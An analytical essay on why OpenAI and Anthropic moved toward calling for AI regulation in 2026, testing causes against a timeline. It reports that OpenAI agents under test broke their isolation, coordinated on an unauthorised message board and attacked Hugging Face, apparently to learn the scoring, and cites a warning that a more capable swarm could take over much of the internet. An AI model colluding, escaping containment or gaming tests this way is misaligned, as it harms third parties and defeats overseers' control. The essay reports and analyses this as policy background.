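Americans' distrust of the government on AI rose by five points between 2024 and February 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI went from opposing a state safety law to asking for mandatory national requirements, and Anthropic went from cautious support for SB 1047 to asking for a regulator that could block its models. Distrust was almost as high in 2024, so distrust alone probably does not explain why the labs changed their positions.

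The labs moved in three stages in 2026. Anthropic published its framework in June. On 12 September Amodei called for slowing the pace at which AI improves, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed the idea or its direction. On 30 November the labs made another round of statements, including Altman and Brockman's. A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some explanations for some stages:

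| Possible cause | When | Before June proposal? | Before 12 September? | Before 30 November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public distrust of the government on AI | High since at least 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More capable models | Spring 2026 onwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State laws | SB 53 in force from January | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's share offering | Expected by September, filed in October | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
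| Democrats win Congress | November | No | No | Yes |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | No | No | Yes |

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate for an alarm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei wrote that although nobody was hurt, a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

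He gave the incident as one of his two reasons for the September proposal. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. But in June, before the break-in, he had already asked for a regulator that could block models. He did so because he thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI now threatened public safety and national security.

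Anthropic had also predicted its own change of position, writing in its 2024 letter to Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once people better understood how to make AI safe. Its June proposal came just under two years later. This suggests that growing capabilities mattered more to Anthropic than public opinion did, since it had planned to ask for stricter rules as the risks became clearer. OpenAI made no such prediction in its letter, so the break-in by its own agents could easily have mattered more in its case.

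State laws probably affected which rules the labs asked for more than whether they asked for rules. In 2024, when no state had passed such a law, OpenAI already wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement in November that a federal law should be a floor that most state laws may exceed, which a company mainly trying to escape state laws would not have written.

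The share offerings could have made the labs either more or less willing to call for caution. A reputation for caution may attract investors, and Gavin Baker, a technology investor, called Amodei sincere but said the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. But the suggestion of a pause also caused a dip in global markets, which could have hurt a share sale. The experts who told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to want public favour also thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

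The Los Angeles Times reported that California's suit alleges the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came two months after the September statements, so it could have affected only the last round, as one of several pressures. The elections had just given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI and that Democratic leaders wanted a bill. A lab that expects a law has good reason to propose one before somebody else does. The prospect of a law may have mattered earlier too, since *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate by mid-September.

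The labs' own employees were another source of pressure. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) notes that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned days before the September essay, saying that colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By late November, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Companies compete hard for these people, and Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Their fears were about the models and had little to do with whether the public trusted a regulator.

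Public distrust may still have made the alarm more effective. If most people had believed the government had AI under control, the break-in might have worried them less, and the labs might have felt less need to respond. Nobody can test this with American evidence alone, because distrust was high throughout. A country with similar labs and a trusted regulator would provide a comparison, but most leading labs are American.

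### Supporting laws and obeying orders

Anthropic reached level four on the acceptance scale by supporting three state laws, and level five in June, when it withdrew its models under compulsion. OpenAI reached level four when it endorsed the Massachusetts bill. Google has proposed an industry-funded system, which is closer to level one. Meta signed the accord but has opposed review before release.

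The backlash hypothesis explains the autumn of 2026 fairly well if the main cause was alarm about AI rather than distrust of regulators. It does not explain Anthropic's June proposal, which came before the break-in. The capture hypothesis fits Google's plan and Anthropic's October draft, but it does not easily explain why a company responded to criticism by asking for stricter rules. Both companies supported laws despite public distrust of the government, which weakens the legitimacy hypothesis as applied to the public. That hypothesis works better when applied to the companies' own trust, since Anthropic's draft would have limited the power of the department that had just used that power against the company.
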